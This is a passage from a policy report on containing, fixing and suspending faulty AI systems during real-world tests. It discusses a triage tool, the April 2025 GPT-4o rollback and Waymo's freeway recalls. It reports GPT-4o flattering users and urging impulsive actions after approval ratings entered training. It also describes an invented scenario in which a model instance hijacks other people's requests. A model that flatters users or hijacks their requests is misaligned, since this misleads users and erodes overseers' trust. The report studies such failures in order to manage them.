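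The paper describes measures that a company can combine. It recommends a low threshold for gentle responses, such as output filtering, and a high one for shutdown. Some responses should be automatic, because nobody can take back the design of a pathogen once a model has sent it to someone. People also need a way to intervene manually when the thresholds miss something. Customers in safety-critical fields should agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

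Cutting off most users but exempting essential ones can leave a malfunctioning system with the people it would harm most. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small set of essential customers when users mark more than 3% of a model's answers as unsatisfactory. The cause is an instance of the model that is hijacking other people's requests. It is still running, so about 15% of the essential customers' requests keep getting unrelated answers. The security team concludes from those answers that someone has hacked the system, and it shuts the model down completely. Only tests after the shutdown show that the model itself was responsible. Exempting essential customers makes sense only if the company has reason to think that the fault won't affect them.

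The whole approach also assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot limit their requests or take it back. O'Brien and colleagues exclude downloadable models from their paper.

Nvidia's framework for frontier risk borrowed most directly from this list. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 paper and includes limits on features, autonomy, tool use and requests, as well as rollback, with full removal from the market as a last resort. It groups these measures by how they reduce a risk score of up to 64, which combines likelihood, severity and how easily people can observe the hazard. A cap on requests slows the onset of harm, and a watermark makes harm easier to detect. In the paper's example, three such controls reduce the score of a model that could spread disinformation from 49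 to 5. A score like this helps engineers choose controls before release, but it is less useful during an incident, when they have to decide how much to switch off.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is closer to an escalation rule. If people are using its systems in an incident, the company may revoke their accounts. If letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably raise the risk, xAI may shut it down fully until it has developed "a more targeted response". The order is sensible, because a company that does not yet know the cause cannot tell which narrow measure would work. But the word "may" governs both steps, so the framework commits xAI to neither.

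Other companies have adopted the general idea but published less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on triaging, mitigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, and adding stronger monitoring. Companies still had much to improve at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the median company 21% for risk treatment, which covers how it reduces risks.

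### Containment before correction

Containment stops a harm immediately, and correction removes its cause. O'Brien and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call the second step remediation and use "corrections" for every measure they list. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling the account is containment, and retraining the model so that nobody else can do the same is correction. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed for that design, but limiting access to the model may still prevent another.

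Correcting a fault is slow because engineers have to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix has not created new faults. Suppose this takes three weeks in the triage trial, during which 1,050 patients arrive. If the tool is causing harm at the intolerable rate of 4 in 1,000, about four of them will wait in severe pain, compared with about one if nurses worked alone. The developer could hide the tool's ratings in perhaps an hour, without knowing why the tool fails, and spare about three patients that wait.

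Containment also tends to preserve evidence, because most of these measures leave the model unchanged and investigators can still examine the version that failed. Retraining or overwriting the model could destroy that evidence, and EU law restricts such changes until the authorities know of a serious incident.

Waiting to learn more can be reasonable when the team is watching closely and can step in before anyone gets hurt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn who it is and how to keep them out. This reasoning does not apply in the emergency department, where further observation would leave a patient in pain without their consent. Another argument for waiting is that a broad measure takes the tool's benefits away from people it was helping. This is a good reason to narrow the measure as soon as the cause is clearer, but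 a weak reason to delay it, because a patient can usually wait a week for better software more easily than three hours with a missed heart attack.

When containment stops the complaints, finding the cause seems less urgent, and a recheck meant to last a week can continue until the nurse doing it gets tired and careless. Each temporary measure therefore needs an end date, by which the developer must have corrected the cause or moved to a stronger response.

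### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

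According to the fuller account, the model did well on most of the checks before release, including OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable test results, and it decided to launch the model.

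The A/B test was the closest thing to a real-world test, but it measured the wrong things, including thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. People tend to like agreement, so a model that flatters them can score better on approval while becoming worse for them. A stopping threshold based on approval would therefore not have stopped this test. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

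OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

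Changing the system prompt was a good first step because it required no retraining. OpenAI said the change quickly mitigated much of the negative impact, but it gave no measurements and did not rely on the change for long. Users were still exposed for several days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a harm affecting one user in a million could have reached hundreds of people.

Correcting the cause took longer. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to offer an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try models early, improve its A/B tests, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, compared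 the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The promised changes concerned future launches, however, and neither account mentions contacting people who had acted on the model's advice.

### People the system has already harmed

Containing a fault does not help the people it has already affected, and most of them will not come forward. Suppose the triage tool's fault began with an update ten days ago, and about 500 patients have passed through since. The hospital can use the log to find the patients the tool rated low and have a doctor review their records, starting with those who went home without a diagnosis. Some of them may still be in danger, so a phone call can prevent harm as well as tell them what happened. The developer cannot do this alone because the hospital has the names and telephone numbers, so their agreement should also settle this in advance.

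Patients need to know that software contributed to their rating, what went wrong and what they should do now. Their right to have an output reversed is of little use if they do not know it was wrong. Developers may be reluctant to tell people before an investigation establishes the cause, since they could alarm patients who were never harmed or appear to admit liability. They can avoid much of this risk by saying that the cause is not yet certain. For a patient with an untreated condition, waiting for certainty would be worse than a warning that might prove unnecessary.

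Undoing a decision can involve more than changing the output. A doctor should examine the patient again, and the hospital should correct the medical record so that the next doctor does not rely on the low rating. An employer using the ranking software should reconsider the rejected applicant, or at least invite them to apply for the next vacancy if the job is gone. The system can also harm people without rating them wrongly. If the tool moved some patients up the queue unnecessarily, others waited longer, and a search of low ratings alone might not find them.

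People whose harm cannot be undone can still receive care and compensation. Article 60 makes the developer liable under existing EU and national law for damage caused during the test. But the patient may have to prove that the delay caused the injury, which is difficult for someone who was already ill. Unlike Article 60, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires Member States to ensure that compensation systems exist, through insurance or a similar arrangement. A developer can close much of this gap by buying insurance and promising free follow-up treatment before the test starts, when it does not yet know who will need either.

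Practice for frontier models is less developed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend warning safety-critical customers first and considering refunds or service credits. They also suggest that contracts exempt emergencies from uptime guarantees, so that a company does not feel pressure to put a dangerous model back online. These measures concern paying customers, and O'Brien and colleagues consider best practice unclear on remedies for the people who use those customers' products.

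### The risks of mitigating in place

The main objection to reducing harm while the test continues is that people stay exposed to a system that has already caused harm. Those who join after the incident also face a different choice because the fault is now known, and they should hear about it before consenting. If a hospital keeps using its old consent form, new patients agree to a test that no longer matches its description.

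The fix may also fail or cause new problems. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to produce the sycophancy, and a hurried repair could interact badly with other changes in the same way. The triage developer can reduce this risk by running the corrected model on past patients' logged cases before using it on new patients. This test is quick and puts no patients at risk, but it cannot show how nurses will respond to the new ratings.

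Changing the system mid-test also affects the results, because the developer then has data on two versions and may not have enough on either. Users change their behavior too. For example, nurses who have just heard about a missed heart attack will check the tool's ratings more carefully for a few weeks, so the harm rate may fall even if the fix did nothing.

Changing the system mid-test also complicates the stopping boundary. Suppose the triage trial has recorded two harms in 250 uses. The running score is about 2.03, and a third harm would take it past the limit of 2.77 and stop the trial. If the developer installs a fix and resets the score to zero, the trial will normally stop only after three more harms, or five in all. A developer could put off a stop indefinitely by releasing a patch and resetting the score whenever it neared the limit.

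Never resetting the score has the opposite flaw, since the old version's harms would count against a new version that is a real improvement. It can also make the rule too lenient, because the old version's harmless uses would count in the new version's favor. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping two scores, one that restarts with each version and one that counts every harm in the trial, and stopping when either reaches its limit. This raises the chance of a false alarm somewhat, but being able to change the system while people are still using it justifies that.

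## Judging whether a mitigation is adequate

After a developer changes a system or the way people use it, someone must decide whether the change is good enough for the test to continue. Article 60(7) of the AI Act sets no standard for that decision, and the sandbox rule in Article 57(11) refers to "adequate" and "effective" mitigation without defining either word.

A measure is effective if it lowers the risk, and adequate if it lowers the risk enough. Suppose a senior nurse rechecks every low rating from a hospital's triage tool and catches half of the dangerous ones. Her check is effective, but few people would call it adequate if the other half are missed heart attacks. A developer in a sandbox could argue that the authority's power to suspend depends only on whether mitigation is "effective", so any measure with some effect lets the test continue. The authority has a good answer, because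 the paragraph granting that power also requires adequate mitigation and leaves its other supervisory powers intact.

### Standards that developers can borrow

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation also uses the word "effective", but to describe the repair, replacement or refund that a company must offer buyers when it recalls a consumer product. That meaning doesn't help a hospital decide whether a patched triage tool may rate its next patient. The regulation defines a safe product as one with no risks or only minimal and acceptable ones, which gives the hospital no threshold either.

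The risk-management rules in Article 9 of the AI Act are more useful. They require developers of high-risk systems to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks they have identified. Developers must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control what they cannot remove, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. Article 9 does not bind anyone yet, but a real-world test is meant to check a system against those requirements, so it would be odd to repair the system to a lower standard.

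Makers of medical devices already work to a similar standard, ISO 14971, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its device rules. The maker has to check that a safety measure is in place and works, evaluate the remaining risk, look for new risks from the measure, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause of a problem. For self-driving cars, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants a restriction lifted to submit data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to it.

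These texts support a test with six conditions:

| Condition | Authority for it | What goes beyond the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the cause | The Medical Device Regulation's definition of corrective action | Applying it to systems that are not medical devices |
| The measure acts on that cause | The same definition, and "targeted" measures in Article 9 | Accepting a measure that only blocks the harm, while it remains temporary |
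| The measure has worked under the conditions that produced the harm | The check on effectiveness in ISO 14971, and testing under Article 9 | Insisting on those particular conditions |
| The remaining risk is acceptable for the people who bear it | Article 9 and ISO 14971, which both require acceptable remaining risk | Asking who bears the risk, and who gets to accept it |
| The measure creates no serious new hazard | ISO 14971, and Article 9 on how measures interact | Very little |
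| Monitoring would reveal a recurrence | ISO 14971, and the monitoring part of the testing plan | Setting a time within which someone must notice |

No law or standard contains the whole list of conditions. The list and the rule that a fix must meet every condition are this report's synthesis, and no regulator has to follow them.

Identifying the cause is especially hard with AI, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output. OpenAI could only give its best guess about which changes had made GPT-4o sycophantic. A practical standard is whether engineers can make the fault appear and disappear. If the triage tool underrates patients when their notes have passed through translation software, but rates the same patients correctly from notes written by a bilingual doctor, the developer knows enough to design a fix without a full account of what happens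 inside the model.

A temporary measure, such as having nurses instead of the tool rate patients who need an interpreter, can be adequate before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Knowing the cause becomes important when the developer wants the tool to rate those patients again.

The developer should test the mitigation under the conditions in which the tool failed. If it failed on crowded night shifts, when nurses type short, hurried notes, a clean result on tidy daytime records is weak evidence that the mitigation works. The developer should also include cases that resemble the original failures without copying them, since engineers can easily tune a model to pass the exact cases it failed.

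Acceptable risk is the least defined of the conditions, because ISO 14971 and Article 9 set no level and leave the first judgement to the company. The company gains from continuing the trial, while patients bear the risk. One way to correct for this is to have an ethics committee judge whether patients would still consent if the consent form described the known fault and how often it still occurs. Bystanders never see a form, so someone independent has to judge on their behalf.

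A fix can also move the harm elsewhere or hide it. If engineers retrain the tool to rate patients who use interpreters as more urgent, it might send all of them to the urgent queue, where they delay people who need a doctor more. Having the tool withhold a rating whenever its confidence is low could help, but the log would no longer contain the errors that reviewers used to count. Reviewers would then need another signal, such as a doctor's review of 20 random records a week.

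### How long a fault must stay away

A fault may fail to recur after a fix just because the test was too short. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars enters a closed lane once per 100,000 freeway miles on average (an invented figure). Engineers install a fix, and the fleet drives another 100,000 miles without entering a closed lane. Even if the fix did nothing, there was a 37% chance of that result.

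The rule of three measures how much a clean run proves. If the true rate is p per mile and the events are independent, the chance of no events in N miles is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean run of N miles would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/N. After 100,000 clean miles, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 miles, three times the rate before the fix.

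To show that the rate has at least halved, the developer needs the upper bound on the rate to fall to 1 in 200,000 miles, which takes 3 × 200,000 = 600,000 miles without an incursion. Showing a tenfold reduction takes 3 million miles. The distances become impractical for very rare harms. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

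Each incursion during the run increases the distance required. With one incursion, the bound becomes about 4.74/N and the developer needs roughly 950,000 miles. With two, the bound becomes 6.30/N and the distance rises to about 1.26 million miles. The developer should choose the distance and the permitted number of incursions beforehand. If it instead extends the run after each incursion, it gets several chances to pass and needs a sequential boundary like the one for stopping thresholds.

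Modest improvements will also usually fail the clean-run test. A fix that exactly halved the rate would still lead to three incursions in 600,000 miles on average, and it would pass only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the fix would have to cut the rate by about 96%, to one incursion in 2.7 million miles. A failed run therefore shows only that the developer has not proved the fix good enough, and the fix may still have reduced the rate.

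The old rate is usually uncertain as well. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 came from three incursions in 300,000 miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 485,000. At 1 in 485,000, the fleet would have about a 29% chance of driving 600,000 miles without an incursion even if nothing had been fixed.

Counting the situations in which the fault can occur, here lane closures, is often quicker than counting miles. Suppose the cars pass a closure every 500 miles. The old rate was then one incursion in 200 closures, and 1,200 closures without an incursion would show that it had halved. That is the same amount of evidence as before, but engineers can collect it faster by sending cars with safety drivers to known closures, staging closures on a test track, or replaying recordings in simulation. Simulation is the cheapest and least convincing method, because it includes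 only the kinds of closure that somebody thought to simulate.

In the triage trial, about five patients a day need an interpreter. If the tool dangerously underrated 1 in 20 of them, the developer would need 120 such patients in a row without an error to show that the rate had halved, which would take 24 days. During that time, the hospital can hide the new ratings from nurses so that any errors don't affect patients' care.

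### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo changed its cars' behaviour around freeway closures twice in 2026, and after each change the cars drove into construction zones again. Most of this happened in a commercial taxi service rather than a real-world test, but the company also had to judge whether a fix was good enough.

The technical details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until operational changes had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

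On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. At least one car that drove through a construction zone that month was carrying passengers. One of them, Elliot Slade, said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the car sped up past the signs and lights with police in the distance, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die.

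Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Under US vehicle-safety law a recall can consist of a software update, so Waymo did not have to withdraw the cars. It began installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless-capable car by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that passengers could take freeway rides again from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo's *Waymo returns to freeways after recall* noted that the company had told TechCrunch the return would include areas with construction. In September Waymo added freeway rides in Austin.

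On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, but let its taxi service continue on other streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quoted the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The department said these incidents happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after the events of 18 May.

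Press reports give different impressions of whether the police encounter was a ground for the order. The department's formal hazard finding mentions only construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, wrote that the ban followed both incidents. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), a DMV spokesman said that the police encounter also contributed to the order.

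The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to MyNewsLA, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in the conditions they are designed for. The department will review the evidence before deciding. Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

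The November incursion near Burlingame was probably not isolated. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car-news site AutoSpies' account of a later recall filing, Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

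### Where the June remedy fell short

As described, the June remedy matched the defect well. Waymo had said that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

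The wording leaves some doubt about the cause, however. Waymo left the form's cause field blank, and a reader cannot tell which fault led to which of the thirteen spring incidents. The April fix shows why this matters. It dealt with planned closures and missed signs, but a month later the cars entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. If a company defines the cause as "the car missed this sign", it may correct that error and leave the more general weakness in place.

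The larger gap is the lack of evidence that the remedy worked. The report does not give the number of closures that updated cars had passed, the share they had wrongly entered, or an estimate of the remaining failure rate. The version that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June, a day after it began installing the software, described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. The company may well have had test results that it did not publish. But even if it had replayed all thirteen incidents and the new software had handled every one correctly, that result would be compatible with failing at about one closure in five. The evidence would be weaker still because twelve of the incidents happened on two days and engineers had presumably studied all of them while writing the fix.

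The remedy could also have created a new hazard. A car that slows down on a freeway because it wrongly suspects construction endangers the traffic behind it. There is no sign that this happened, but the original defect was similar, since the cars drove into one hazard while avoiding another.

If AutoSpies' figures are right, monitoring revealed the recurrence, but Waymo responded more slowly than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn it kept offering freeway rides through at least eight incidents, then three more on 9 November, and stopped on the day of the state's order. A rule to halt freeway service the same day any driverless car enters a closed lane would have stopped the rides at the first of the eight incidents.

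Waymo could reply that the autumn incidents had new causes and that the June fix had solved the old problem. No public account settles whether this is true. But construction workers face the same danger whichever software fault sends a car through the cones, so a sensible escalation rule treats a recurrence of the same harm as a failed mitigation until the developer shows otherwise.

Waymo had already faced a similar dispute over school buses. Its cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when the company announced a recall in December 2025, it said recent software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. All the affected cars already had the new software by then, according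 to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Two more incidents with school buses occurred in Austin in January, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining them.

NHTSA opened a review on 9 November 2026 to determine whether that fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The company answered that it had received no citations since March. Eight months without a citation is some evidence that the fix worked, but its strength depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered, how many violations went unrecorded, and how much of the period fell in the school holidays.

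### Whether a good overall record excuses a recurring fault

Waymo's serious defence is that its cars are much safer than human drivers. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over its driverless miles, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It made a similar argument when it returned to freeways in July, when a spokesperson told KJZZ that the data showed the company was making roads safer (*After a 2-month pause for updates, Waymos gradually return to Phoenix freeways*, 2026).

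If those figures hold on freeways, Waymo would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, so restricting its cars could hurt people. Some riders who want a fast trip would take a car with a human driver instead, and a few of them would be in crashes that Waymo would have avoided. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled a related choice in 2017 and found that allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver generally saves more lives in the long run than waiting until they are nearly perfect. A regulator that halts a service over every fault would lose much of that benefit.

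Outside evidence gives Waymo's general claim some support. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analysed federal data and found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. Raw counts can make Waymo look worse because they ignore how far its cars drive. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the trucking magazine Land Line, noted that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California by 19 November. A California State Assembly analysis described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit and credited it with 61.5 million miles since 2023.

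Waymo's overall record, however, is weak evidence of how its cars handle closed lanes. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026, so most of its miles are probably on city streets. Crash statistics also leave out the incursions because nobody crashed, so miles driven at speed past a road crew count as safe if the car hits no one.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. Eleven autumn incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as 24% of incursions, even if the incidents were independent. It would be more useful to compare Waymo cars with human drivers passing the same closures. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and sometimes kill workers. If Waymo's cars enter them less often, the company has a strong argument for keeping them on freeways, and it could publish its cars' figures.

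An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Riders get a quicker and probably safer trip, while the extra danger falls on construction workers who never agreed to it. For this reason, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that beating human drivers on average is not enough. A company could reach a good average while moving risk onto vulnerable people, or while its cars drive in ways that would count as negligent for a person. The cars' faults are also correlated, because they all run much the same software. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

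Defenders of the comparative argument can answer that every safety technology shifts some risk, and that refusing all such shifts would mean accepting more deaths. This is a good reply when the fault is an unavoidable part of the benefit, but a much weaker one when the company can remove the fault and keep the benefit. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry made this distinction in 2017. It required driverless cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers, and said that if they did, "technically unavoidable" remaining risks should not prevent their introduction. That allowance does not cover a fault that a company can avoid by keeping its cars off certain roads for a few months.

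The DMV's reasoning fits that distinction. The state's rules refer to an "unreasonable risk" and an "imminent hazard", and neither standard depends on how a company's cars compare with human drivers on average. The department acted on repeated incursions without waiting for anyone to get hurt. But it restricted the cars only in the setting where the fault recurred and left the taxi service running on city streets, where Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. Riders there keep whatever safety benefit the cars bring.

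Article 9 of the AI Act would lead to the same result, since it requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. A triage tool that catches more heart attacks than nurses do could still fail that requirement if it regularly underrates patients who need an interpreter. The hospital can have nurses rate those patients and keep using the tool for everyone else.

The choice is harder if the errors follow no pattern that staff can recognise in advance. The hospital then cannot remove the harm without removing the tool, so the decision has to depend on how the tool compares with nurses working alone. The comparison should cover the same patients over the same period and include those the tool makes worse off. If the tool still performs much better, stopping the trial would probably cause more harm than the fault does, and the developer can reasonably continue, provided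 it tells patients about the fault and keeps looking for the cause.

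## Suspending a test and deciding whether to resume

Halfway through a trial, the developer rarely has enough data to compare a faulty tool with nurses working alone. If the tool may be hurting patients and nobody can predict which ones, the developer should suspend the trial until it knows more.

### When to stop instead of patching

A developer should suspend a test when every other measure would come too late. Suppose the triage tool misreads blood pressure from one type of monitor. The hospital uses that monitor on about five patients a day, and the tool gives 1 in 20 of them a dangerously low rating. Engineers can filter out those readings, but installing the change takes four days, and until then nurses cannot tell which monitor took a reading. About 20 of these patients will arrive in that time, so on average one will get a dangerously low rating. The hospital can prevent that by switching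 off the rating screens the same afternoon.

A hospital that does not know what caused a harm does not always need to suspend the test, since it may be able to exclude the patients at risk. But if three patients with nothing obvious in common are harmed within a week, no measure short of suspension is sure to protect other patients.

The case for suspending a test is stronger when the same harm recurs after a fix. Recurrence means the developer's explanation of the cause was wrong or incomplete, so the developer should be less confident in its next fix. Waymo restricted freeway driving again in May 2026 for this reason, when its cars entered closed lanes a month after an earlier fix.

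The developer suspends a test when it reaches the stopping boundary, or after a single unexpected death, to find out whether the tool is at fault. The tool may turn out to be harmless.

### How much to halt

A suspension should cover everything that shares the suspected cause. Suppose three hospitals of the same size use the same version of the tool, and a patient at one of them dies after a low rating. If the fault is in the software, each hospital was equally likely to see the first death, so the lack of deaths at the other two doesn't show that they are safe. The developer should halt the test at all three. It can limit the halt to one hospital if the evidence suggests a local cause, such as a records system that sends the patient's pulse in the wrong field.

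A suspension can be limited to one feature, such as the tool's ratings for children, or to one version, if the harm began with an update. Halting a version is difficult because developers keep copies for testing and demonstrations, and another hospital may not have installed the latest software.

In some tests the developer can stop enrolling new people while those already taking part continue. This makes a large difference in a trial of software that monitors heart patients at home for months, but none in an emergency department, where each patient depends on the tool for a few hours.

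When the cause of the harm is unclear, it is better to halt the test too widely and narrow the halt later. Stopping the triage tool everywhere for two days gives about 100 patients at each hospital the care they would have had without the trial. Leaving a faulty tool running at two hospitals exposes about 200 people to a danger that the developer already suspects.

What "halt" means also depends on the system. The hospital can suspend the triage tool by hiding its ratings while the software keeps running. That wouldn't work for an AI agent that acts on other computers, because running it creates the danger. The developer has to stop it or cut it off from everything it could affect.

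### Stopping without causing new harm

Patients already in the queue when the trial stops still have the tool's ratings. If the tool gives 30 patients a day a low rating and they wait three hours on average, about four of them are waiting at any moment. A nurse can reassess them in 40 minutes, and the suspension procedure should make this the first step.

The hospital also needs a way to work without the tool. During a six-month trial, nurses may lose the habit of rating patients themselves, and a manager may have cut a shift because the tool was saving time. The plan should therefore keep enough staff on call, and the department should practise a shutdown before it needs one. A self-driving car needs a different kind of fallback. It has to pull over before its software is switched off, because a shutdown at speed would be worse than most faults.

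Some test subjects come to depend on the system. Someone with paralysis who speaks through an experimental AI device could lose the ability to call for help if the developer disabled it overnight. US rules on medical-device studies include an exception for a similar danger. If a doctor taking part in a study breaks its rules, the sponsor must promptly either get the doctor to comply or end the doctor's participation. A doctor who is removed must return or dispose of the device, unless this would put a patient's rights, safety or welfare at risk. A developer that suspends a test can adopt the same exception and let the patient's own doctor decide whether stopping or continuing is more dangerous. Anyone who keeps the device needs closer monitoring and a clear explanation of the fault.

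To preserve evidence, the developer should turn off automatic deletion on the day of the halt, including on the hospital's own systems. If the system is an AI agent, engineers should cut its network access, copy the state of the machine it is running on, and only then shut it down, since shutting it down first can erase the record of what it was doing.

Article 60 of the AI Act lets subjects who withdraw from a test ask the developer to delete their personal data immediately. A patient angry about a bad rating might use that right and erase the best evidence of the fault. The article has no exception for investigations, although EU data-protection law lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims. The developer can explain the problem to the patient and ask to keep the record until the investigation ends.

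### Deadlines in US medical-device studies

US rules for clinical studies of medical devices, which date from 1980, set deadlines for stopping a harmful study. The current text is in *Investigational Device Exemptions* on the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations. The rules apply to the sponsor, the organisation that starts the study, and to the investigators, usually doctors, who run it at each hospital.

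These rules take effect when there is an "unanticipated adverse device effect". This is a death, a life-threatening problem or a serious effect on health or safety that is caused by the device or associated with it, and whose kind, severity or frequency the study plan did not predict. The term also includes other serious, unforeseen problems that affect subjects' rights, safety or welfare. A known harm can therefore count if it happens more often than predicted. For example, if the plan expected one lasting injury in 5,000 patients, three in the first 1,000 would count.

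The sequence is:

1. The investigator reports the effect to the sponsor and to the ethics board as soon as possible, and at most 10 working days after learning of it, according to eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports*.
2. The sponsor evaluates the effect immediately. It must send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the ethics boards and the other investigators within 10 working days of first hearing of the effect.
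3. If the sponsor determines that the effect presents an unreasonable risk to subjects, it must stop every study, or part of a study, that presents that risk. It must do so as soon as possible, within 5 working days of the determination and within 15 working days of first hearing of the effect.
4. The sponsor may resume only after both the ethics board and the FDA approve.

21 CFR 812.46 calls the stop a "termination", but it defines termination as any discontinuance before the study is complete and allows the study to resume, so in practice the stop can work as a suspension.

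Both deadlines in the third step apply, so the sponsor must meet the earlier one. A sponsor that reaches its conclusion on the third working day has until the eighth, but one that reaches it on the twelfth has only three days left, which discourages slow evaluations.

These limits are still long for software. If an investigator took the full 10 working days and the sponsor the full 15, five weeks would pass. The tool would triage 1,750 patients in that time, and at the intolerable rate about seven of them would wait in severe pain, compared with about two if nurses worked alone. The words "as soon as possible" are supposed to prevent this, but proving that a sponsor missed a date is much easier than proving that it could have moved faster.

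The duty to stop also depends on the sponsor judging the risk unreasonable, a term the regulation does not define. A sponsor that judges the risk reasonable can continue, but it must send its evaluation to the FDA and the ethics boards, which may disagree.

| | US device rule | AI Act, Article 60(7) |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a stop | The sponsor determines that an unanticipated effect presents an unreasonable risk | A serious incident that the developer has not mitigated immediately |
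| Deadline for stopping | 5 working days from the determination and 15 from first notice | No number of days |
| What must stop | Every study, or part of one, that presents the risk | The test |
| What resuming requires | Approval from the ethics board and the FDA | Mitigation has taken place |

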